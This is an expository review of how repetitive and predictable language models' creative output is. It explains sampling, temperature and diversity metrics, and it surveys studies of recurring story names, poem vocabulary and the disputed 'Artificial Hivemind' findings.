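# How consistent language models are when asked to be creative, and what this says about their predictability

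## What consistent, varied and predictable mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A creative prompt is a request with many acceptable answers, such as a story, a poem, a metaphor or a list of ideas. If someone sends "Write a metaphor about time" to the same model ten times, the answers will usually differ in wording, but most may compare time to a river. Two people could then disagree about whether the model is consistent if one compares the wording and the other compares the images.

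Researchers can also disagree about whether consistency is desirable. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation in output is good or bad depends on the task. Users want the same answer every time they ask for the capital of France, but different answers when they ask for ideas. Developers who set limits on dangerous advice want the model to keep to them however a user words the request. Researchers in these areas use different terms for what is often the same measurement, and Dhingra attributes the confusion to how rarely they state their goal.

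### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one attempt to the next, set out the calculation. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability of coming next is

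p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

or, more briefly, p_i ∝ exp(z_i/T), where the sum in the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the model computes a new set of scores for the token after that. The loop runs until the answer is complete. One answer drawn in this way is a sample.

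T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which lead to these probabilities, here in rounded percentages:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Token 2 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Token 3 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Token 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

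The odds of token 1 against token 2 are exp(1.15/T), so they fall from about ten to one at the lowest temperature in the table to less than two to one at the highest. The four tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T. Software that offers a "temperature 0" setting usually takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

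Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, only tokens 1 and 2 in the table would remain, with their probabilities rescaled to about 0.76 and 0.24. Tokens 3 and 4 could then never appear at that point.

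The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. The output distribution is the set of these probabilities over all possible answers to one prompt. The probability that a model compares time to a river is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that do so, in whatever words. That sum can be close to one even though each answer is very improbable. A single early token can determine the comparison, and the dozens of tokens sampled after it then change only the wording.

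### Base models and post-training

The scores come from training, which has two broad phases. The first produces a base model, trained only to continue text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers to prompts. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for this. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more probable.

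*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes the stages in that order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one reasoning model in the family was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in initial pretraining, then on some 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, then on around 200,000 preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning. Not every model follows this sequence. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and added another alignment stage at the end, and an Olmo 3 variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Unlike temperature, which only changes how the software draws from the scores, post-training changes the scores themselves.

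### Four kinds of consistency

The most direct kind of consistency is across samples, meaning how similar a model's answers are when it gets the same prompt repeatedly with the same settings. Similarity among these answers is called within-model repetition. For an agent, a system in which the model's output also triggers actions such as searches or database queries, the equivalent of a sample is a run, one complete attempt at a task. Variation matters more for agents. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support agent, a difference of a few tokens determines whether the agent looks up an order or escalates the case to a human.

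Consistency across wordings is separate from consistency across repeated runs of the same prompt. "Write a metaphor about time" and "Write a metaphor involving time" have different output distributions, even if the user means the same thing by both. A model could repeat itself almost perfectly on each wording and still answer the two differently. Dhingra's safety case requires consistency across wordings, because a limit that holds for one phrasing of a request is of little use if it fails for the next.

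Consistency across models, or between-model similarity, is the similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) quotes metaphors from several models. A small Olmo 3 model wrote of a river "carving canyons in the soul", a larger one of a river that carves its path "through the landscape of our lives", and a model from the Tulu family of a river "always flowing in one direction". All three use the image of a river, though their wording differs. Quoted examples like these illustrate between-model similarity but don't measure how common it is. They also don't show how often any one model repeats itself, because several models could produce the same image most often while the rest of each model's answers varied widely.

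Finally, a model may change between versions. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider can update a model, or the hardware that runs it, while the user's prompt and settings stay the same. Findings about creative output therefore apply primarily to the version the researchers sampled, and anyone who wants to rely on them later has to sample again.

### Exact text, output distribution and habit

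Predicting the exact text of the next answer is the hardest kind of forecast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are up to 50,000^20, or roughly 10^94, possible sequences of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to have a realistic chance of guessing a story's exact wording. Someone who controls the whole setup can reproduce a sampled answer word for word, because the random numbers used in sampling come from a deterministic algorithm. They need to use the same starting value, or seed, and keep the model, prompt, software and numerical conditions the same.

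Users of an online service do not control all of this, and setting the temperature to 0 does not fully make up for it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which one large model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because each addition involves rounding, a different order can slightly change the tokens' scores and reverse the ranking of two that are nearly tied. With routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The variation is therefore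 an engineering problem, but removing it slows the system. In a separate speed test, the modified system took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard one finished in 26.

A forecast of the output distribution is less demanding than a forecast of the next answer, and often more useful. It gives the share of answers of each type, such as 80% rivers and 20% other things. Testing it takes many samples. A person can know the distribution perfectly and still be wrong about the next answer, just as someone who knows a die is fair cannot predict the next throw.

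A model habit is a tendency in wording, content or conduct that recurs across samples and across prompts. For example, a model might end its stories with a reconciliation whether the prompt asks for a fable, a war story or science fiction. Someone who knows this can predict something about the ending of a story nobody has requested before, though not the exact wording of any sentence. Establishing a habit requires samples from different prompts, because a tendency seen with only one prompt might be due to that prompt. Showing that the habit is peculiar to one model also requires comparison with other models.

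### Measuring variety

If one can sort answers into types, such as the thing to which each metaphor compares time, entropy gives a standard measure of their variety. For types with probabilities p_i it is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when every answer is of one type, and it grows as the answers spread over more types and more evenly. But it isn't proportional to the number of types. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Jost compares two ecological communities, one with eight equally common species and one with sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, but their entropies, with logarithms to base 2, are 3 and 4. This is because entropy measures the uncertainty about which species a sampled individual belongs to. Jost converts entropy to a number of species by taking its exponential, here 2^H, which gives 8 and 16. The result is the effective number, which is how many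 equally common types would be as varied as the distribution.

Take an invented model that compares time to a river with probability 0.8 and to each of twenty other things with probability 0.01. The river contributes 0.8 × 0.223, or about 0.18, to the entropy. Each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.605, which makes about 0.92 for all twenty. The total is 1.10 and the effective number is 3.0. A model that used three metaphors equally often would have the same effective number, and it would be much harder to guess:

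| | River at 0.8, twenty others at 0.01 | Three metaphors at one third each |
|---|---|---|
| Different metaphors | 21 | 3 |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Best single guess is right | 80% | 33% |
| Two samples use the same metaphor | 64% | 33% |

Someone who always guesses "river" for the lopsided model will be right four times in five. The remaining fifth of the answers come from the twenty rare metaphors, which form a heavy tail, meaning many individually rare answers that together make up a noticeable share of the output. This tail accounts for more than four fifths of the entropy. For this reason, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), whose counts of real metaphors in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* are similarly lopsided, interpret the effective number alongside the share of the most common answer. Another check, from Jost's framework, is a version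 of the effective number that gives common types more weight. It is calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, and is about 1.6 for the lopsided model and still 3 for the even one.

All these figures depend on how finely the answers are sorted. If a second reader split every metaphor evenly into two types, such as slow rivers and fast rivers, the effective number would double to 6 with no change in the answers. Anyone who claims mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few answers when many would be acceptable, therefore needs to say what they counted as the same answer.

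Embedding similarity avoids sorting altogether. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings of two answers point in the same direction and near 0 when their directions have little in common. Fifty answers from one model make 1,225 pairs, and the average score over those pairs measures within-model repetition. Pairs that take one answer from each of two models measure between-model similarity. Unlike a word-by-word comparison, this method can give a high score to two answers that express the same idea in different words. But it combines topic, format, style and idea into a single number. Two metaphors about time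 score as similar partly because both are short sentences about time, so a high score means little without a baseline, which is the similarity expected if the effect under study were absent.

### Two tests of creativity

Many studies of creative output borrow their prompts from psychology. In the Alternative Uses Task, which goes back to Guilford's work of 1967, people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* used a pen and scored fluency as the number of uses a person lists, flexibility as the number of categories they fall into, and originality as the average mark three raters give them on a scale from 1 to 5. A fourth score, elaboration, measures detail. In the human data behind *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), 240 people listed 1,739 uses for a brick, about seven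 each. A language model can list as many uses as requested, so *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) fixed the number in its prompt. This makes fluency uninformative and leaves originality and variety to compare.

The Divergent Association Task is a shorter test. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) asked 8,914 people for ten words as different from each other as possible. A program then estimated how far apart the words were in meaning, with "cat" and "dog" close together and "cat" and "thimble" further apart. In the scoring method used in *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, the program averages the distances between all 21 pairs of the first seven valid words. Scoring takes little effort and needs no raters, but distance between words measures novelty at most. Words picked at random from a dictionary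 may also be far apart in meaning, so *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compared language models' scores with those of randomly drawn words.

Psychologists designed both tests to compare people, and the standard scores measure the spread of ideas within one answer. A model that gave the same ten words with very different meanings every time would score very well on the Divergent Association Task, even though anyone who had seen one of its lists could predict the next. To learn how much a model's answers vary, researchers have to give it the same test many times and compare the answers with each other.

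## The case that creative output is narrow and repetitive

On this view, language models keep reusing a small stock of names, places and images. The most striking evidence comes from prompts that ask for a story without saying what it should be about. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave such prompts to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5.4-Mini from OpenAI and a small Olmo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used five wordings, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and gave each model each wording 1,000 times. This produced 20,000 stories and 12.8 million words.

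The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of these stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. The name Elias appears in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

To find these words, Hamilton and Mimno had another model extract the first names, settings and professions from every story, and kept the 663 words that at least half of the four models had used. They then used a changepoint analysis, which looks for where a curve bends, to separate the few words that cover most stories from those that add little. This left eleven: the three names, "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of the eleven appears in 88.3% of the stories. With the next 50 words added, coverage rises to 98%, and about half of the stories combine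 a name, a profession and a place.

The 88.3% should be treated with some caution, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the words from the same stories in which they then counted them. Every collection of stories has a most common name and setting, so a list made this way will always cover many of the stories. The rarity of the words elsewhere is better evidence. In a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words, while in the generated stories it occurs about 2,400 times per million, or about 900 times as often. The table gives the rates for five of the words in each model's stories and in the novels.

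| Uses per million words | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 7.2 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

All four models write about lighthouses far more than novelists do, but their character names differ. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's, while all three names are rare in Claude's. The 26.5% figure for Elias is pooled across the four models, so someone who knew which model was writing could predict the name much better than that figure suggests. Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models in how often the core words appear overall, but the models could still differ greatly in which core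 words they use.

In June 2026, 404 Media reported that stories about a character called Elias Thorne were flooding self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. Daniel May, a software engineer, had found that almost nobody searched Google for that name until late 2025 and that searches rose sharply in early 2026. When he typed "tell me a story" into several chatbots, including Grok and DeepSeek, he often got stories about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. This evidence is anecdotal, but it includes chatbots that Hamilton and Mimno did not sample.

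### Tracing the words to training data

The simplest explanation would be that a model reproduces the word frequencies in its training text. Hamilton and Mimno could check this for Olmo 3 because its developers publish the data. They built a classifier to separate fiction from other text, then counted the core words at each phase of training.

Pretraining doesn't explain the pattern. In the fiction among Olmo's pretraining documents, "Elias" occurs 4.0 times per million words and "Elara" 1.2 times, roughly as rarely as in the novels. Both names are more common in the post-training fiction, at 52.7 per million words for "Elias" and 108 for "Elara", a name that is practically absent from published novels. But these rates are still far below those in Olmo's own stories, where "Elara" is about 60 times as frequent as in the post-training stories and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as frequent.

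Of the 78,958 stories that the classifier found in the post-training data, 3,053 (3.8%) contain any of the eleven words. The share rises from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference optimisation (where Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer of each pair) and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Most of the stories with these words still come from supervised fine-tuning, because it contains 68,674 stories, compared with 6,876 and 3,408 in the later stages. Much of the remaining fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, along with crude humour and adult content, none of which resembles what Olmo writes when asked for a story.

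The 3.8% is approximate. On a balanced test set, a quarter of the passages that the classifier labelled as fiction were something else, so the true number of stories is uncertain. Even if only half of the 78,958 were stories, the share would still be below 8%. Counting "baker" and "mayor" pushes the share up, because both are ordinary words, no more common in the post-training fiction than in novels. A story about a small-town mayor counts towards the 3,053 even if it has nothing else in common with the lighthouse stories.

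These counts show that the story Olmo writes most often is not simply the most common one in its training data, but they do not show that the 3,053 examples caused the habit. Testing that would mean removing the examples, repeating the post-training and checking whether the lighthouses disappeared. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model safe and helpful, steers Olmo away from copyrighted characters and adult material and so leaves the blandest stories as the safe choice, but they leave testing this to future work. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the count for Claude, Gemini or GPT, because their training data is not public. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably learned from similar preference data, which would explain why models from rival companies share the habit, but this is still a guess.

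### Larger models and more specific prompts

The four models are small and the prompts contain unusually little detail, which a sceptic could object to. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models so they could generate more stories for the same money. They write that larger models in the same families behave the same way, but they give no counts for the larger models.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested both points in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* Their ten models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, which were among the strongest available in early 2026. Each model wrote two stories for each of 44 premises from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. They compared the stories in triplets that shared a premise, judging which of two candidates told a story closer to the reference story. For the large-scale comparison, GPT-5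 broke every story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model measured how similar these were. This method agreed with human readers on 82% of the judgments in a test set of 100 triplets.

If a model's two stories on one premise had no more in common than stories by different writers, the method would pick the story by the same model about half the time. It picked that story in roughly 80 to 90% of cases for Claude, Gemini and GPT, and in 74% for Kimi. All the stories in a comparison shared a premise, so the subject of the prompt cannot explain this. The stories were also similar in plot, which word counts do not measure. But the test shows only that a model's second story is usually closer to its first than a competing story is, not how close the two are, and some of the competing stories were written by humans or much weaker models.

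For names there is an absolute figure. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 20 models that wrote stories in four languages from texts and images. They asked how likely it is that two characters drawn at random from a collection of stories share a first name. If N is the number of characters and c_i the number who have name i, the probability is

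Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

which is the sum of squared shares behind Jost's second version of the effective number, corrected for drawing without replacement. Before they applied any remedy, it averaged 7.3%. A writer who chose among fourteen names with equal probability would produce about the same rate. Among 100 characters there are 4,950 pairs, and about 360 of them would be namesakes. Since the stories started from supplied texts and images, the repetition of names isn't limited to prompts that leave everything open. As in the lighthouse study, the favoured names differ by model, and they also differ by language.

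### A million poems

Asking for a story without specifying a subject tests only one kind of request. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) varied the request widely. They took 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects from the archive of the Poetry Foundation, an American literary organisation, and combined every form with every subject to get 3,720 pairs, such as a haiku about incarceration. Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every pair, so that one researcher's phrasing would not shape all the results. Sixteen openly available models then answered the 70,680 prompts with about 1.13 million poems. These sixteen had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so none was among the largest systems of 2026.

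Given the same haiku prompt about incarceration, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model, from Meta, with "Cold steel walls confine". To see how typical such overlap is, Matthews and Hamilton measured it with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct content words that two poems share by the number that appear in either. Two poems with 30 distinct content words each, eight of them in common, score 8/52, or about 0.15. For pairs of poems by the same model, in the same form and on the same subject, the average score ranged from 0.096 for the larger Olmo model to 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen models, made by Alibaba.

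Poems on the same subject share some words no matter who writes them. Matthews and Hamilton therefore also compared pairs of poems with the same form and subject but with models chosen at random. Every model's own poems overlapped more than these mixed pairs did, so part of the repetition comes from the individual model rather than the subject.

Some words recur on almost any subject. "Light" appears in more than 40% of every model's poems, and in 65% of those by the smallest Ministral model, from the French company Mistral. The genre may explain this, since poets have always written about light, and Matthews and Hamilton give no figure for how often human poems on these subjects use the word. Words that only one model family overuses are stronger evidence, because the other models would use them too if the genre were responsible. "Plea" appears in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma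 models, depending on size, and in no more than 2% of any other model's. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used "quiet" in 66% of its poems.

Openings repeat as well. Ministral models started 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", although the prompts covered 248 subjects. Models from different companies also reused the same titles, even though nobody had asked for titles. Eleven models wrote a total of 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

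The total vocabulary, however, is large. Among rhymes no more than two lines apart, each model used 3,794 to 6,929 different words in 9,817 to 20,077 different pairs, most of them rarely. The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs account for 31 to 50% of all the rhymes, depending on the model, and the most frequent 1% of content words account for 46 to 62% of word occurrences. In a collection of 1,442 published poems, these shares are 12% and 25%, but the comparison is difficult because that collection is much smaller. Larger samples include more rare words, which increases the number of words in the top 1%.

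Matthews and Hamilton call this pattern laziness, meaning that a model mostly uses a few of the many words and rhymes it produces somewhere in a huge sample. The term suggests a lack of effort, but they measured only a lopsided distribution with a heavy tail. It is still a useful term because no request could bring out more rhymes if a model could produce only a few, while a model that can produce thousands but rarely uses them might write differently under other conditions.

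It is less clear which conditions those are. Larger models rhymed more distinct words, with a correlation of about 0.77, but the share of a model's vocabulary that it rhymed had no reliable relation to size. Overlap also varied by form, from 0.082 for couplets to 0.159 for haiku. In their conclusion, Matthews and Hamilton write that the models approach human diversity when prompts are especially rare or unusual, and they advise users to make unusual requests. The advice is plausible, but they average their results across all subjects within a form and don't report a comparison of common and uncommon subjects, which would be needed to support the claim.

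The rarest words are those that only one model family used. Some are errors, such as "unwavsystem", which seems to be "unwav'ring" with a formatting token where the apostrophe should be. The Qwen family used "unrelentless" in 20 poems. Many of the words unique to the Ministral models are French. Others are ordinary words, such as "initially" and "remarkably", which only Gemma used in a poem. Rare output therefore includes both wider vocabulary and mistakes, so counting all of it as creative range overestimates that range.

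### Requests that users actually make

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests from real users. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a public archive of chatbot conversations, and 58% of the queries ask for some kind of creative content. Each model answered 100 of these queries 50 times each, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The researchers measured a model's repetition on a query as the average embedding similarity among its 50 answers.

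In the main group of 25 models, this average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs. Across all the models that Jiang and colleagues tabulate, more than 70, the figure is about 70%. The main group's figure is higher because the group contains the largest or strongest model of each family, and larger models within a family tend to repeat themselves more. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the average exceeded 0.8 on 24 of the 100 queries, compared with 66 for a medium-sized one and 74 for the largest. For one version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, it was 87. Some of the small models' variety may be worthless, since incoherent answers also lower the average and Jiang and colleagues did not score quality. Still, there is no sign in these figures that repetition disappears as models improve.

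In early 2023, when ChatGPT was new, Jentzsch and Kersting used ten differently worded requests to collect 1,008 jokes from it. Over 90% were the same 25 existing jokes (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023).

Jiang and colleagues also found that rewording a request did little to vary the answers. They had a model write four paraphrases of each of 30 queries and collected 20 answers to every version from 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, and answers to different wordings of the same query averaged 0.781, so consistency across wordings was nearly as high as consistency across samples.

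How open a query was also had little effect on how similar the answers were. Three people judged how many reasonable answers each of the 100 queries allowed. The average similarity was 0.800 for queries that at least one of them thought had more than twenty reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. The gap would probably be wider if the models spread their answers over the available possibilities.

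The title *Artificial Hivemind* refers mainly to similarity between models. For pairs of different models, the average similarity between their answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. GPT-4o's answers scored 0.88 among themselves and only somewhat lower with those of other companies' models (0.81 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Asked for a description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though both come from the same company and may share much of their training.

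Jiang and colleagues also checked how easily the models could be told apart. For each query, they pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 main models and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model's answers were distinct from the others'. The models' answers therefore overlap considerably, but far less than they would if all 25 models were interchangeable.

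Their best-known example is the query "Write a metaphor about time". They reduced the embeddings of the 1,250 answers to two dimensions, so that each answer became a point on a map, and reported seeing two primary clusters. The larger centres on "time is a river" and the smaller on "time is a weaver". They concede that this picture may oversimplify. Schaeffer and colleagues go further and dispute both the two clusters and the baseline for the similarity scores. The baseline pairs answers at random, so it mostly compares answers to unrelated queries.

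The queries are another reason to be cautious about the 0.8 threshold. They include requests for another way to say "Fingers crossed that everything goes well" and for a 30-word essay on global warming. Answers to either will be close in meaning whoever writes them. In the human check, 19% of judgments were that a query had fewer than three reasonable answers. High similarity on such queries is a weaker sign of mode collapse than a lighthouse in every second story, because the story prompts allowed almost anything. But the 100 queries are much closer than "Write a story" to what people ask for. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several generations have followed, so the exact percentages are out of date. The story studies of 2026 suggest that the tendency toward similar output has lasted.

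### What an observer could forecast

None of these researchers set out to predict a model's next answer. Their counts nevertheless imply how often certain guesses would have been right, as an inference from the samples that they collected:

| Request | Model | Guess | Share of answers that fit | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story | Four models pooled | There is a lighthouse | 51% | Hamilton and Mimno |
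| A story | Four models pooled | Someone is called Elias | 26% | Hamilton and Mimno |
| A story | Claude Haiku 4.5 | The title is "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" | 56% | Hamilton and Mimno |
| A poem in any of 15 forms on any of 248 subjects | Any of 16 models | It contains "light" | Over 40% | Matthews and Hamilton |
| The same | Ministral 3 family | It begins "in twilight's hush" | 17% | Matthews and Hamilton |
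| A joke | ChatGPT in early 2023 | A scarecrow wins an award | 14% | Jentzsch and Kersting |

These rates are high for requests with so many acceptable answers. Someone who knew nothing about a human author would hardly ever correctly guess the setting of that author's next story. Two of the guesses concern exact text, and an observer can predict the title of Claude's next story word for word more often than not.

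The two large studies support different kinds of forecast. Hamilton and Mimno's five story prompts are nearly identical, so their counts describe the distribution of outputs for one request. The counts allow a good forecast of the next answer to that request, but only a tentative forecast for anything else. Matthews and Hamilton found the same words and openings across thousands of combinations of form and subject. This is a model habit in the sense defined earlier, so the forecast extends to new requests. For example, a Ministral model asked for a sonnet about tax law will probably mention light.

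Knowing which model is writing helps a lot with some guesses. "Mara" would be a poor guess for Gemini but a good one for GPT-5.4-Mini, and "plea" is worth guessing only for a poem by Gemma. The model matters less for the lighthouse. All these rates may be somewhat lower in fresh samples, because the researchers picked the most frequent items after seeing the answers.

Even if every guess in the table is right, most of the story is still unpredicted. In a Gemini story that Hamilton and Mimno reprint, Elias has spent forty years as keeper of an obsidian tower that signals to the stars, and he tends a sphere of captured nebula instead of a lamp. Someone who knew the counts could have predicted the name, the job and the building, but not the nebula or what happens to Elias afterwards. Thennal D K and Hatzel's results imply that plots recur too, but they measured how similar stories are to each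 other and did not list the recurring plots, so a forecaster can't tell from their figures which plot to expect.

The unusual answers are even harder to predict. About 400 of the 20,000 stories contain none of the 61 most common words, and roughly half or more of each model's rhymes fall outside the 1% it uses most. These counts show how large this remainder is but give almost no information about what the next item in it will be. A user who specifies a name, a place and a profession has already fixed the three features that were easiest to guess. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts but publish no counts for them, so there is no rate for predicting which other features of such a story would be the usual ones.

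## The case that the sameness has been overstated

Critics of the hivemind finding agree that models keep returning to the same ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined *Artificial Hivemind* in September 2026 and found that a single image, the river, dominates the models' metaphors about time. They dispute Jiang and colleagues' description of the pattern as two clusters, the baseline for judging its size, and the conclusion that it has to be fixed through training.

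### Two clusters or one

Jiang and colleagues pooled metaphors about time from 25 models and saw two groups on a map of their embeddings, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them newer. They asked for metaphors about time and eleven other topics chosen in advance, such as love, silence, food and the Internet. They collected 50 answers per model on each topic, for a total of 9,000 metaphors.

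The map is a weak basis for counting groups because it shows only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the new data, these two directions account for 25 to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and it takes 60 to 110 directions to reach 90%. If the answers formed two tight clusters, a few directions would account for nearly all the variance, so this result rules out tight clusters. But as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, it doesn't show that the answers are varied, because embeddings of ordinary text usually spread over many directions.

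Clustering algorithms found more than two groups but disagreed widely about how many. Across the twelve topics, one algorithm found 22 to 41 groups, another 6 to 17 and a third 4 to 23. Jiang and colleagues had shared 2,150 of their original answers about time, which came from 43 openly available models. In these, the same algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 groups. When Schaeffer and colleagues drew samples of 750 from these answers, to match the size of their own collection, two of the three algorithms found at most three groups. The answers in a group may share only a recurring phrase, so the number of groups is not the number of ideas.

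Reading the answers gives better evidence. Claude Fable 5, a model that had written none of them, went through both collections and recorded everything to which each answer compares time:

| Time is compared to | 750 answers from 15 models | 2,150 original answers from 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

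An answer with several comparisons counts once for each, and the table leaves out the rarer ones, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Weaving is not among the two most common images in either collection. To check the labels, another instance of Claude labelled 100 random answers from each collection without seeing the earlier labels, and its main comparison matched them in 100 and 96 cases, respectively. Two instances of one model could misread answers in the same way, but anyone can easily check whether an answer mentions a river.

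Schaeffer and colleagues describe their results as one dominant comparison plus a heavy tail. The dominant comparison is beyond doubt, but the tail comes largely from a few models that list several metaphors when asked for one. Five of the 15 models did this, including three Gemini models in more than 80% of their answers, while none of the OpenAI models did. Of the 37 comparisons in the newer collection, 26 appear only in these lists. Among the 617 answers that give only one metaphor, 85.1% use the river, and the effective number of comparisons is 1.86, compared with 6.23 when the lists are included. In the original collection, one Qwen model that brainstormed in lists supplied more than a third of all the comparisons. Without that model, the effective number falls from 7.1 to 2.05.

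The answers are very repetitive in their use of the river image, but they vary more in what they use it to say about time. Claude recorded 49 different points, such as that nobody can keep a moment. Some points are more common than others, so the effective number is about 15.

Time is also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind thesis. In a separate exercise, Claude sorted 100 answers on each topic by their core idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature and 24% of those about food. The average embedding similarity among one model's answers was 0.85 for time, the highest of the twelve topics, and 0.74 for food. The average across all topics was 0.805, consistent with the similarity of more than 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues reported for most of their queries. By this measure the newer models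 have not become more varied, although time, the best-known example, exaggerates how narrow they are.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

The dispute about the size of the effect is over which baseline to use. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. To show that this is high, they compared it with pairs of answers to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that comparison and found that the pairs from different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, with only about one in 2,000 above 0.8.

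Such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. A shared subject, vocabulary or format each raises the score, and these two texts have none of them in common. Two answers to the same prompt share all three, whether models or people write them. The low baseline therefore shows only that the models stayed on topic.

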